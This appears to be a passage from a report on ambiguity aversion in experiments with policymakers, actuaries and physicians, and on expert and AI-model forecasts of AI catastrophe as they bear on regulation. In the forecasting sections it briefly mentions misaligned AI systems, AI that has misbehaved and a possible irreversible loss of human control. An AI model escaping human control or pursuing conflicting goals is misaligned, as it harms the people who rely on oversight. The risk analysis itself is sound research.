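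### Can a miscalculation explain it?

The coin-flip urn was included to test whether ambiguity aversion reflects a mistake about probabilities. A bet on this urn wins with a probability of exactly one half, just like a bet on the balanced urn. People who see this are said to reduce the compound risk, meaning that they treat a two-stage gamble as the equivalent single gamble. In 2007 the economist Yoram Halevy reported that students who did so were almost always ambiguity neutral. If that held generally, ambiguity aversion would look like a by-product of poor arithmetic, and governments would do better to correct it in their officials than to build it into policy.

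| Attitude to the mystery urn | Treated the coin-flip urn as even | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 17 | 5 |
| Averse or seeking | 24 | 34 |

Of the 58 policymakers who were not neutral, 24 correctly treated the coin-flip urn as even. Twenty-two of these 24 avoided the mystery urn, whose odds they didn't know, and two preferred it. An inability to combine two stages of chance can't explain their choices. The students gave a clearer result, with 102 of the 150 who were not neutral treating the coin-flip urn as even.

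The two attitudes are still related among the policymakers. If they were independent, about 30 of the 58 would have treated the coin-flip urn as even, instead of 24. Confusion among the other 34 could have contributed to this association, but there are also more ordinary explanations. Fourteen of the 17 people in the top left cell had no preference in any of the three comparisons. They may have followed expected utility exactly, or they may have been busy delegates who gave the same answer three times to finish quickly. Either would produce an association.

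The coin-flip urn is also about as easy as a two-stage gamble can be, because the coin flip alone decides the outcome. Berger and Bosetti chose it for that reason. But a person could work out its odds correctly and still make mistakes with the 101 mixtures that the mystery urn might hold, so the 24 cases rule out only the simplest kind of error.

Attitudes to the experts' urn predicted attitudes to the mystery urn much better than attitudes to the coin-flip urn did. When Berger and Bosetti included both predictors in one statistical model, people with no preference about the experts' urn had 14 times the odds of being ambiguity neutral, while having no preference about the coin-flip urn made no clear difference. This is partly because the experts' urn also has unknown odds, so attitudes to it and to the mystery urn measure much the same thing. But the experts' urn and the coin-flip urn both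 have two stages, so most people can't have been reacting to the number of stages.

The results are less reassuring when the 80 people are split into groups. The last two rows group them by how closely their temperature estimates matched a set of climate forecasts shown earlier in the interview, which is a rough test of skill with numbers. A few people are missing from some rows.

| Group | Not neutral about the mystery urn | Of those, treated the coin-flip urn as even |
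|---|---|---|
| Negotiators | 30 of 43 | 7 of 30 |
| Other delegates | 28 of 37 | 17 of 28 |
| From OECD countries, which are mostly rich | 30 of 42 | 20 of 30 |
| From other countries | 27 of 36 | 4 of 27 |
| More skilled with numbers | 31 of 39 | 19 of 31 |
| Less skilled with numbers | 27 of 40 | 5 of 27 |

The middle column hardly varies, so neither skill with numbers nor country of origin seems to affect how people react to unknown odds. The last column varies a great deal, and most of the people whose choices rule out a simple miscalculation were not government negotiators. A miscalculation could still explain the choices of 23 of the 30 negotiators who were not neutral.

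### Actuaries

*Unraveling Ambiguity Aversion* (Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti, 2023) compared 84 actuaries with 125 Bocconi students, using data from the card-deck experiments described earlier. Actuaries price risks for a living, so they should show almost no ambiguity aversion if poor arithmetic causes it. The actuaries were attending an international congress in Berlin in 2018 and had worked in the field for 13 years on average. Only one actuary in ten played for the €200 prize.

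The table gives the average premium for avoiding each deck in favour of one known to be half red and half black, as a share of the value of whichever of the two bets the person preferred.

| Deck | Actuaries | Students |
|---|---|---|
| All red or all black, with a 50% chance of each | −0.7% | 1.0% |
| 25% or 75% red, with a 50% chance of each | 2.3% | 13.6% |
| All red or all black, with unknown chances | 12.1% | 13.0% |
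| 25% or 75% red, with unknown chances | 10.6% | 18.1% |
| Any mixture | 19.0% | 19.1% |

The second row shows the effect of training. Students gave up a lot to avoid a gamble that was merely complicated, while actuaries gave up almost nothing. In the last row, the two groups' premiums are the same. An actuary with the average premium who valued the simple bet at €90 would have valued the bet on an unknown mixture at about €73.

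The premium for the complicated deck had a correlation of 0.48 with the premium for the unknown mixture among students, but only 0.11 among actuaries, which is indistinguishable from zero. Of the 35 actuaries who were not ambiguity neutral, 15 treated both decks with known chances as equal to the simple one, compared with only 19 of the 96 non-neutral students.

The study later appeared in *The Review of Economics and Statistics*. In *Risk Experts Are Just As Afraid of the Unknown As Everyone Else*, a summary for her university, Bosetti concludes that the reaction resembles a preference. The study is stronger evidence for this than the Paris result, because the actuaries' skill is not in doubt and the experiment measured how much they would give up to avoid ambiguity. But it doesn't show that the preference is wise. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, who never claimed that ambiguity-averse people can't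 calculate, suspect a habit learned from dealing with better-informed opponents. Actuaries have plenty of practice with such opponents, since customers often know more about their own risks than the insurer does.

In a typical Ellsberg experiment, somebody knows what is in the urn. Chen, in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?*, removed that person's advantage while leaving the odds unknown, and people then preferred the ambiguous bet. In the students' deck experiment, the colleague who had prepared the decks was absent but knew what was in them. Both groups may therefore have been avoiding a game in which someone else knew more.

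Other researchers have surveyed insurers about decisions closer to their work. According to Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti, such surveys typically find that insurers would charge more for cover when the probability of a loss is ambiguous than when it is known. The insurers' answers had no financial consequences, and they may also have a commercial reason to charge more. An insurer that doesn't know the odds will tend to attract the customers for whom its price is too low, so even an ambiguity-neutral insurer has a reason to add a margin.

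### Physicians and a new disease

In *Are physicians rational under ambiguity?*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2024) used a real uncertainty instead of urns or card decks, which are far from anyone's professional knowledge. Between 6 and 16 April 2020, when little was known about COVID-19, they asked 127 American physicians and 130 other Americans to bet $10 on how the daily number of new cases in the country would change. The options were a fall of more than 5%, a rise of more than 10%, or anything in between. Participants also bet on the Dow Jones share index, divided into three ranges in the same way.

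The researchers measured people's matching probabilities for single ranges and for pairs of ranges. A matching probability is the known chance of winning that a person finds as attractive as a bet on the range or pair. For an ambiguity-neutral person, matching probabilities must average 33% across the three single ranges and 67% across the three pairs, whatever the person believes.

The physicians' indices for COVID-19 imply averages of about 38% for a bet that covered one range and 45% for a bet that covered two. These add up to 83% instead of 100%, which indicates a modest aversion to ambiguity. The gap between them is only 7 percentage points when it should be 33. The physicians hardly distinguished between the two kinds of bet, which is an extreme case of likelihood insensitivity.

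The other participants were about as averse to ambiguity as the physicians. When betting on shares, they were more insensitive, and on average they valued a bet on two ranges no more than a bet on one. For bets on the disease, however, the researchers could not detect a difference between the groups, so medical training seems to have given the physicians no advantage there.

Careless answers would also make it harder to detect a difference between one range and two, and $10 is not much to physicians who earned an average of $159,000 a year. However, participants had to pass a comprehension question, and when the researchers repeated a question, the answers did not differ systematically from the first ones. The physicians came from many specialties, so few may have known much about epidemics, and April 2020 was a stressful month for physicians.

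An AI regulator with similar attitudes would react too weakly to evidence. Suppose a safety test shows that a dangerous failure is twice as likely as the regulator thought. This should matter a great deal, but a regulator who treats different ranges of probability much alike may barely change their decision. Good news would also have too little effect. Gao and colleagues recommend decision trees and other aids to calculation, along with records of how similar events have turned out. Such records would help with ordinary faults in AI systems, but none exist for a first catastrophe.

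### How officials use forecasts

A regulator's attitude to ambiguity matters only after the regulator has taken in what the experts say. In *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues studied how people take in expert forecasts. Their participants were 140 European business students and 217 people at the same Paris conference, more than half of whom were active negotiators.

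The researchers first asked for the probability that the world would warm by less than 2°C by 2100, by 2–3°C, by 3–4°C or by more than 4°C. Only 18% of the policymakers gave four probabilities that added up to 100%, so the researchers rescaled the others. They then described a path for future emissions, showed the range of warming that climate models predicted for it, and asked for the probabilities again on the assumption that emissions followed that path.

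About 19% of the policymakers adopted the models' forecast almost exactly and another 61% moved towards it, but on average their answers stayed closer to their first estimates than to the forecast. About 18% didn't change any of their four figures. The students started with similar estimates but moved further, and a quarter of them adopted the forecast.

Being slow to change one's mind is different from disliking unknown odds, though both could make an official keep an existing policy. Bosetti and colleagues suggest several reasons why the policymakers were reluctant to revise their estimates. The policymakers were more confident in their first estimates than the students were. Negotiators, who revised their estimates least, may not have wanted to depart from their country's position. Some participants may have estimated how likely the emissions path was instead. The researchers consider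 it rational for anyone without special knowledge of climate models to adopt the forecast. That seems a little strict, because someone who suspects that all the models share a mistake has a reason not to rely on them fully.

The format of the forecast affected policymakers' answers. One chart showed only the average and the range that held 90% of the predictions, while another added a dot for every model's prediction. The policymakers who saw the dots gave answers closer to the forecast, but the students reacted in the same way to every chart. This suggests that a list of experts' separate estimates, such as 0.1% and 2%, may influence a regulator more than a statement that the chance is between 0.1% and 2%. However, the dots did not help with the most extreme outcome on the list, warming of more than 4°C, and extreme outcomes are the ones that worry people most about AI.

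### Framing, sunk costs and elections

Experiments on elected politicians have mostly used known odds. The most famous problem comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease threatens 600 people, and an official must choose between a programme that will save 200 of them for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the certain programme. But when researchers describe the same options in terms of deaths, as 400 people dying for certain or a two-thirds chance that all 600 die, most people choose the gamble.

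In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and compared them with people who were not politicians. The wording of the tasks strongly affected the politicians' willingness to take risks. The politicians were also more likely than the others to stick with whichever policy the researchers described as the status quo, and to put more resources into a failing project because they had already spent so much on it. Another experiment, reported in *How politicians make decisions under risk*, found that politicians and students both broke the rules of expected utility, but politicians did so less severely.

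Each of these habits can be mistaken for ambiguity aversion. An official who prefers the status quo will refuse a new AI system and keep an old one even when the odds for both are known. An official who hears that a ban would "save" 200 jobs may choose it, and may reject the same ban on hearing that 400 jobs would be lost anyway. The results also weaken one argument against ambiguity aversion. Al-Najjar warned that it could lead governments to policies that depend on sunk costs, but politicians already make such choices in problems with no ambiguity.

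Sheffer and Loewen (2019), in *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, gave 440 serving local politicians in the United States a version of the disease problem. They reminded some of them that the decision was public and could affect the next election. The reminder made politicians more willing to gamble, but only if they wanted to stand again. People often assume the opposite, that public scrutiny makes officials cautious.

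We can infer little from this about a civil servant who assesses AI systems and never stands for election. The gamble in the disease problem is also a bold rescue attempt, which voters may admire even if it fails. An AI regulator who gambles by permitting a system gets little credit if nothing goes wrong and heavy blame if something does. We don't yet know whether accountability makes officials more or less averse to unknown odds, as opposed to known ones.

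### Deciding for others and in groups

The policymakers, actuaries and physicians in these experiments all bet for themselves. Gao and colleagues chose this design because a doctor advising a patient may also be thinking about a lawsuit or whether the patient will take the medicine. But a regulator's decisions mainly affect other people, and there is little evidence about ambiguity aversion in decisions made for others.

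The closest result comes from an experiment in which German legislators chose between outcomes that different people rank differently. In *Politicians' Social Welfare Criteria*, Ambuehl, Blesse and colleagues (2023) found that the legislators put substantially more weight on sparing people their least-favoured option than on giving people their favourite. Suppose 90 people in a town want an AI system to decide welfare claims and 10 consider it the worst option available. A legislator with these values might reject the system even if everyone knew precisely what it would do. Protecting those 10 people is another motive that an observer could mistake for dislike of unknown odds.

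Regulators also tend to decide in groups, and the voting rule can matter more than the members' attitudes. Suppose five people are drawn at random from a population like the Paris delegates, 57.5% of whom are averse to ambiguity. The panel must choose between the balanced urn and the mystery urn. If the majority decides, there is a 64% chance that averse members have enough votes to impose the balanced urn. If a single objection rules out the mystery urn, the chance that someone objects is 98.6%. Agencies that require unanimous approval could therefore act as though they were extremely averse to ambiguity even when nearly half of their staff are not averse to it.

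This calculation assumes that nobody changes their mind during the discussion. In *Ambiguity attitudes and social interactions*, an experiment on ordinary participants, talking to others had no effect on people's bets when they had no incentive to persuade one another. Most of those participants were neutral to ambiguity to begin with, and few were averse to it. Members of a real panel, however, have reasons to persuade each other and differ in how much they know.

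Legislatures seem to give a lot of influence to their best-informed members. In a discussion published by the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes briefing about 75 legislators in a southern US state. He randomly assigned briefings on 16 real bills to see how they changed legislators' positions. According to the center's account of research on the subject, lawmakers take cues from their best-informed colleagues and follow them when they change their minds. A legislature's response to an uncertain danger from AI may therefore depend on the attitudes of the few members who follow the subject.

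### Stories and facts about AI

One large field experiment did involve AI and real legislators. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States in late 2021. Some emails told a story, some offered expert information with a fact sheet, and some only described the think tank. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of faulty facial recognition, and another was about competition with China. Each kind of email had one version about economics and one about ethics, and every email invited the legislator to a webinar.

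Emails with expert information drew 28% more engagement than emails about the think tank, and emails with stories drew 34% more. Schiff and Schiff treat stories and expert information as equally effective. Economic and ethical versions also did equally well. Offices responded more in states with well-resourced legislatures and in states with less experience of AI legislation.

"Engagement" here means clicking a link, signing up for the webinar, or attending it. The experiment therefore measured attention, not legislators' beliefs about the dangers of AI, their trust in anyone's estimates, or their later votes. Some of the clicks may have come from staff, since the emails went to offices. Reading about Williams may have led a legislator to think such errors more likely or to care more about their victims, and neither change would involve a dislike of unknown odds.

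### Testing AI regulators

No experiment appears to have measured ambiguity attitudes among people who regulate AI. The closest research on legislators is about their opinions. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2025), for example, draws on a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states. It is therefore unclear how far the results from Paris and Berlin apply to AI regulators.

There is little evidence that choices between urns predict choices elsewhere, though Berger and Bosetti cite a few studies that found a link, including one on technology adoption in Peru. They also raise the possibility that people are less wary of unknown odds in subjects they feel they understand. A negotiator who avoids the urn with unknown odds might then be comfortable with uncertain climate forecasts. The study of physicians partly tests this idea, and they were as averse to ambiguity about COVID-19 as about share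 prices. Another limitation is that all these bets offered gains, while an AI regulator mainly worries about losses, for which L'Haridon and colleagues found much weaker aversion.

A better experiment would recruit people who assess AI systems for a government and begin with bets on their own subject. Officials could bet that an unreleased AI model will fail more than a tenth of a set of safety tests, and then bet that it will not. As in the study of physicians, the two bets would separate attitudes from beliefs. In half of the bets, the officials should stand to lose money they already have. Following Chen, the researchers should run the tests only after the bets, so that nobody knows more than the officials do. These bets could be settled within weeks, unlike bets on a catastrophe.

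The officials would then decide a realistic case. Each would read a file on a new system, write down a best estimate of the chance of disaster, and permit, limit or refuse the release. The researchers would then ask them to decide again, supposing that new research had confirmed their estimate exactly. Only officials who had refused because of ambiguity would have a reason to switch.

In a matching file, the unknown danger would come from refusing the AI system, which could be one for drug discovery that might help against a pandemic of unknown likelihood. Officials who dislike ambiguity should lean towards permitting this system. Officials who refuse both systems may prefer either restriction or the status quo. The researchers could tell these preferences apart by describing the system to half of the officials as already on the market.

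Researchers could use the same files to test the influences that existing studies leave unclear. Some officials would know that they had to justify their decision to a parliamentary committee, and some would decide in panels after deciding alone. To reliably detect a rise in refusals from 40% to 50% between two separate groups, researchers would need about 385 officials in each, which is probably more than any one agency could supply. They would have to recruit across several countries, or give each official several cases and compare that official's answers across cases.

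## Surveys and forecasts of AI risk

A regulator's aversion to ambiguity matters only if the probabilities are in dispute, and for AI they are. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, lists prominent people's estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, which range from near zero to near certainty. Yann LeCun puts it below 0.01%, Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20% and Yoshua Bengio at 20%, although the three shared a Turing Award for the same line of research. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99.9%.

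Some people who estimate AI risk mean human extinction and others mean a permanent loss of human control, and they have different periods in mind. In September 2026, for example, the head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI will kill everyone above 10% "within the next decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, criticized the figure but restated it as a chance of extinction by 2030, which cuts the period by more than half.

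### Panels of forecasters

Forecasting panels avoid this confusion by giving everyone the same definition and deadline. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), it brought together experts on various threats and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. Longterm Wiki's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) Results* lists 169 participants. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Individual estimates varied far more, from about one in a million to 37%, even after excluding seven people who answered zero and then the highest and lowest 5% of the remaining answers.

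The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers new questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its experts as highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer. In May and June 2026, panellists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe, defined as the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives their answers for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

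In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began asking four leading AI models similar questions. The next table compares the median expert with the median of the four models. The figures in its last two columns come from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| AI catastrophe by | Experts, slow progress | Experts, rapid progress | Experts, no scenario | AI models, no scenario |
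|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% | 6% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% | 12.3% |

The AI models' median forecast for 2050 is three times the experts', and the models' individual forecasts range from 1.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The institute takes these forecasts seriously because an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July 2026. But researchers can score a benchmark only on questions whose answers they know, so a good score is weak evidence of accuracy about a catastrophe in 2050.

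Another group of experts gave much higher figures for smaller catastrophes. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise their own. They defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm on that scale, such as the global collapse of democracy. Assuming that governments and companies took no new measures, the experts' average estimate of the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 kinds of risk. It was 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

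The researchers give a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for that last figure. The interval shows only how precisely they know the average, not how much the experts disagreed. The experts disagreed most about catastrophic outcomes.

The lower threshold explains much of the difference from LEAP, but perhaps not all of it. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 50% chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2035. Together these imply about a 31% chance by 2035. The Delphi panel gave two-thirds of that figure by 2030 for dangerous capabilities alone, with a death threshold 20,000 times as high. The inclusion of harms such as democratic collapse may explain part of the gap.

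The choice of experts probably matters as well. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists selection bias, question wording, and a tendency to stay near the first number that comes to mind as weaknesses of expert surveys. Some members of the Delphi panel had nominated themselves, and all of them rated only the dangers in which they specialized. An even more selective group, 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk in 2026, gave a median estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100.

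A regulator deciding on one release could not use any of these figures directly, because they cover all AI development. The regulator needs to know how much the decision would change the danger. The Delphi study comes closest to providing this, because the experts also estimated the risks assuming that governments and companies made cost-effective efforts to reduce them. Under that assumption, the figure for dangerous capabilities was about 10 percentage points lower, at 12%. But Saeri and colleagues described those efforts in a single sentence, so each expert had to imagine the policies.

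### Debate and new evidence

Discussion has done little to bring the estimates together. Participants in the 2022 tournament argued in teams for months, but the experts and superforecasters hardly converged. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The worried group's median for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap.

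The participants also looked for events by 2030 that would bring their views closer, but they expected even one of the best they found to close only about 5% of the gap. The two groups disagreed much less about the next thousand years, for which the sceptics gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI and the worried group 40%. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the worried group reasoned from what has happened to other species since humans arrived. A few more years of evidence may not settle which starting point is better.

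AI has since advanced faster than either group in the 2022 tournament expected. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a September 2025 follow-up found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that AI systems later achieved.

News of faster AI progress can raise everyone's estimate of the risk without narrowing the range. Suppose a worried forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, while a sceptic puts it at 0.1% and 0.5%. Both think rapid progress has a 20% chance. The worried forecaster's overall estimate is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6%, and the sceptic's is 0.18%. If both then raise the chance of rapid progress to 60%, their estimates become 6.8% and 0.34%. Both estimates have nearly doubled, but the worried forecaster's is still 20 times the sceptic's.

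### The dispute over using the numbers

In July 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Past cases don't help, in their view, because nothing resembling extinction by AI has ever happened, and no accepted theory lets anyone calculate the chance. That leaves personal judgment, and nobody can check how good people's judgment is about very rare events. If a forecaster gives a 2% chance to each of 50 unrelated disasters and none of them happens, the forecaster may or may not have exaggerated, because there was a 36% chance of that result even if every estimate was right. It would take about 150 such forecasts, with no disasters, to cast serious doubt on the 2%.

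Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that the state should not restrict people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". The law professor Matthew Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that this principle would invalidate a great many existing laws. Governments already act on dangers they can only estimate, such as pandemics and climate change. Tokson overstates his opponents' position when he describes them as wanting policymakers to ignore catastrophic risks. Narayanan and Kapoor recommended measures that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, such as general improvements in security. The disagreement is over measures that are justified only if the danger is substantial, such as delaying a release.

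Tokson also thinks that forecasters have a better basis for their estimates than Narayanan and Kapoor allow. They can separately estimate the chance that someone builds an AI more capable than humans, the chance that its goals conflict with ours, and the chance that it then wipes us out. As evidence, they can use narrow systems that already outperform people, AI systems that have misbehaved, and species that humans have driven extinct. Multiplying the three chances gives the overall risk.

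Splitting a forecast into steps makes the reasoning easier to examine, but multiplying the chances of each step compounds the uncertainty. If three steps have chances of 50–90%, 10–50% and 1–50%, the product lies anywhere between 0.05% and 22.5%.

He also relies on a survey in which, he writes, a majority of AI experts gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equivalent. This seems to be a 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers. Between 38% and 51% of them gave at least that chance, depending on the wording of the question, so not every wording produced a majority.

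Tokson recommends the maxmin rule, which chooses the policy with the best worst case, whenever a technology poses a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe. But someone must still decide which risks are nontrivial, and that decision can determine which policy is chosen. One sceptic in the 2023 debate thought the difference between the estimates hardly mattered, because a 1% chance that most of humanity would die called for the same response as a 25% chance. That is plausible for precautions with few drawbacks, but much less so for a ban that would delay new medicines.

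Shendruk objects that extinction percentages are not based on data and distract people from what is really going on. *The AI Risk Spectrum* concedes that nobody can know an objective probability, but defends experts' subjective estimates as an important input to policy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which measures adopted too early may be ineffective, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The report does not recommend particular policies, so governments still have to decide how much evidence is enough.

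### Turning ambiguity into risk

Some researchers are trying to produce better probabilities instead of arguing about the existing ones. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) think analysts cannot even list the harms that AI might cause, which they would need to do before estimating probabilities. They propose that one team write detailed accounts of catastrophes that have never happened, replacing ignorance of the possible harms with ambiguity about their probabilities. Insurance underwriters, working independently, would try to turn that ambiguity into risk by estimating the probability and cost of each catastrophe. Officials would then combine the results, and everyone would repeat the exercise regularly.

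The mathematics starts from a standard insurance model. If *N*(*t*) is the number of catastrophes up to time *t*, and *Zᵢ* is the loss from catastrophe *i*, the total loss is

*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*_*N*(*t*).

When catastrophes strike at a steady rate and their size doesn't depend on their number, the average loss per year is the yearly rate multiplied by the average size. For example, if an AI-assisted cyberattack that closes a region's hospitals would cost $4 billion and has a 1-in-200 chance of happening each year, the average yearly loss is $20 million.

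A detailed scenario helps underwriters estimate the $4 billion loss much more than the 1 in 200 annual probability. They can work out the cost once they know which hospitals close and for how long, but they can't infer from those details how often anyone will attempt the attack. If their estimates of the rate ranged from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50, the expected yearly loss would range from $4 million to $80 million.

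Carpenter and colleagues take their model from American terrorism insurance, and the same limit applies there. In one exercise, the government told insurers to imagine a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium over Atlanta. It specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. The insurers had to estimate their losses, but the published instructions do not require them to estimate how likely the bomb was.

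Vivid scenarios may also distort judgment, because people often find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, even though each added detail makes it less likely to come true. Carpenter and colleagues instead expect that pricing specific stories will restrain exaggerated fears. Having different people write and underwrite the scenarios should help, since the underwriters then have no stake in the stories.

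Estimates are more useful for deliberate misuse, where analysts know many of the steps an attacker would have to take. In a 2024 exercise by the research organization RAND, teams playing terrorists planned biological attacks, and access to a language model made little difference to their plans. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, but it rose to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory problems. It fell back to 0.4% if governments and companies also adopted certain safeguards. Estimates like these let a regulator connect a test result with a change in risk, though the 0.3% is a judgment based on few past cases.

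Cybercrime comes closer to risk in the strict sense because people report losses every year. Reported losses to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert forecast in LEAP is $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Anyone will be able to check those forecasts against the FBI's total, though it includes crimes in which AI played no part. By contrast, Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about misaligned AI systems and the centralization of power, which have no comparable history. Scenarios can help people imagine those harms but can't show how often they occur.

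### What incidents can show

Incidents narrow the estimate of an accident rate quickly only when there are many incidents. If AI agents cause one serious accident in a year, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about one every 40 years to more than five a year. Twenty accidents would give a proportionally narrower interval, from about 12 to 31 a year. Both intervals assume that the rate is steady and the accidents are unrelated, which is doubtful when companies keep releasing more capable systems. To infer the chance of a catastrophe, a forecaster also needs to know how many ordinary accidents there are for each catastrophic one, and people disagree about that ratio.

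Forecasters can also draw opposite conclusions from the same event. After Anthropic voluntarily held back its Mythos model in 2026, some LEAP panellists concluded that AI had become dangerous enough for a major government to restrict a release soon. Others thought such restraint by companies would replace government action.

Public warnings grew in the autumn. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that the researcher's estimate followed a colleague's resignation over similar concerns. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reported that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. These statements show that some well-informed people are very worried, but not that estimates have converged, and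 "meaningful" could stand for almost any probability.

There is no good evidence that the incidents of 2026 narrowed the range of estimates for catastrophe. The 2% for 2050 from LEAP's experts dates from May and June, and the 6% from AI models dates from September, but the forecasters were different, so events in between need not explain the change. A year's experience could most plausibly narrow the range for cybercrime, for which the FBI usually publishes figures the following spring.

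### What officials and the public want

Surveys find wide support for regulating AI. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed elected officials of US counties, towns and cities before and after ChatGPT's release. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, in *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of Americans. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

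| Who answered | When | Number | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local US officials | Spring 2022 | 524 | Should AI be regulated? | 56% in favour |
| Local US officials | May–June 2023 | 504 | The same | 74% in favour |
| Adults in seven countries | December 2025 | 14,239 | How far do you agree that "AI requires regulation"? (1 to 7) | Strong support in every country |
| Adult US citizens | February–March 2026 | 1,330 | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | 65% "too little", 8% "too much" |

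State legislators' views are harder to judge. The survey in *How New Issues Become Polarized* took place in late 2021 and early 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and only about 2% of the 7,355 legislators invited took part. The researchers found broad support for AI policy in both parties, but the legislators who replied may have been unusually interested in the subject.

None of these results measures ambiguity aversion, because people can want regulation for many other reasons, such as expecting harm. Between the two surveys of local officials, the share who thought AI's overall effect by 2100 would be negative rose from 35% to 55%. The officials had also had a year to learn about AI, so some may have found its effects less ambiguous in 2023 even as they became keener to regulate it.

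Political values matter too. Democratic and Republican officials had similar expectations about most of AI's harms and benefits, but 84% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans wanted regulation in 2023. Stricter data privacy rules were the most popular measure, with 80% support. Companies already misuse personal data, so an official can support such rules without being averse to ambiguity.

People who expect AI to turn out well may still want more regulation. In the Annenberg survey, 43% of those who expected AI's impact to be "very positive" said the government had done too little. That group contained only about 90 people, so the margin of error is around 10 percentage points. Some who gave that answer may dislike ambiguity, while others may want protection from rare disasters or from scams.

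Lundgren and Tallberg came closest to studying ambiguity. They showed people pairs of imaginary policies that put either safety or innovation first, and varied who would regulate. People chose the safety-first policies more often, by 12 percentage points. The preference was stronger among those who found AI's consequences unpredictable, as ambiguity aversion would predict. But it was also stronger among those who thought AI risky or expected it to affect them personally. The researchers examined each of these views separately, and people who call AI unpredictable may also think it more dangerous. To isolate the effect of ambiguity, the researchers would have to compare people who expect the same harm but differ in how sure they are, and check that both groups care equally about preventing it.

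Questions about danger often don't reveal how likely people think a disaster is. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a September poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. One person may call a 1% chance of extinction moderate because the loss would be great, while another may reserve the word for a 30% chance. Likewise, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. A researcher could have good reason to agree with them without facing any ambiguity, for example if they were certain that the chance of disaster was 20%.

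## Economic models of regulation under ambiguity

Surveys cannot easily separate ambiguity aversion from people's other reasons for wanting regulation, but an economist can isolate its effect in a mathematical model by changing one assumption and keeping the rest fixed. Economists first did this for climate change, and found that ambiguity aversion makes the best policy stricter only under certain conditions. Most economic models of AI regulation leave ambiguity out, and those that support caution do so for other reasons.

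### When ambiguity aversion calls for stricter policy

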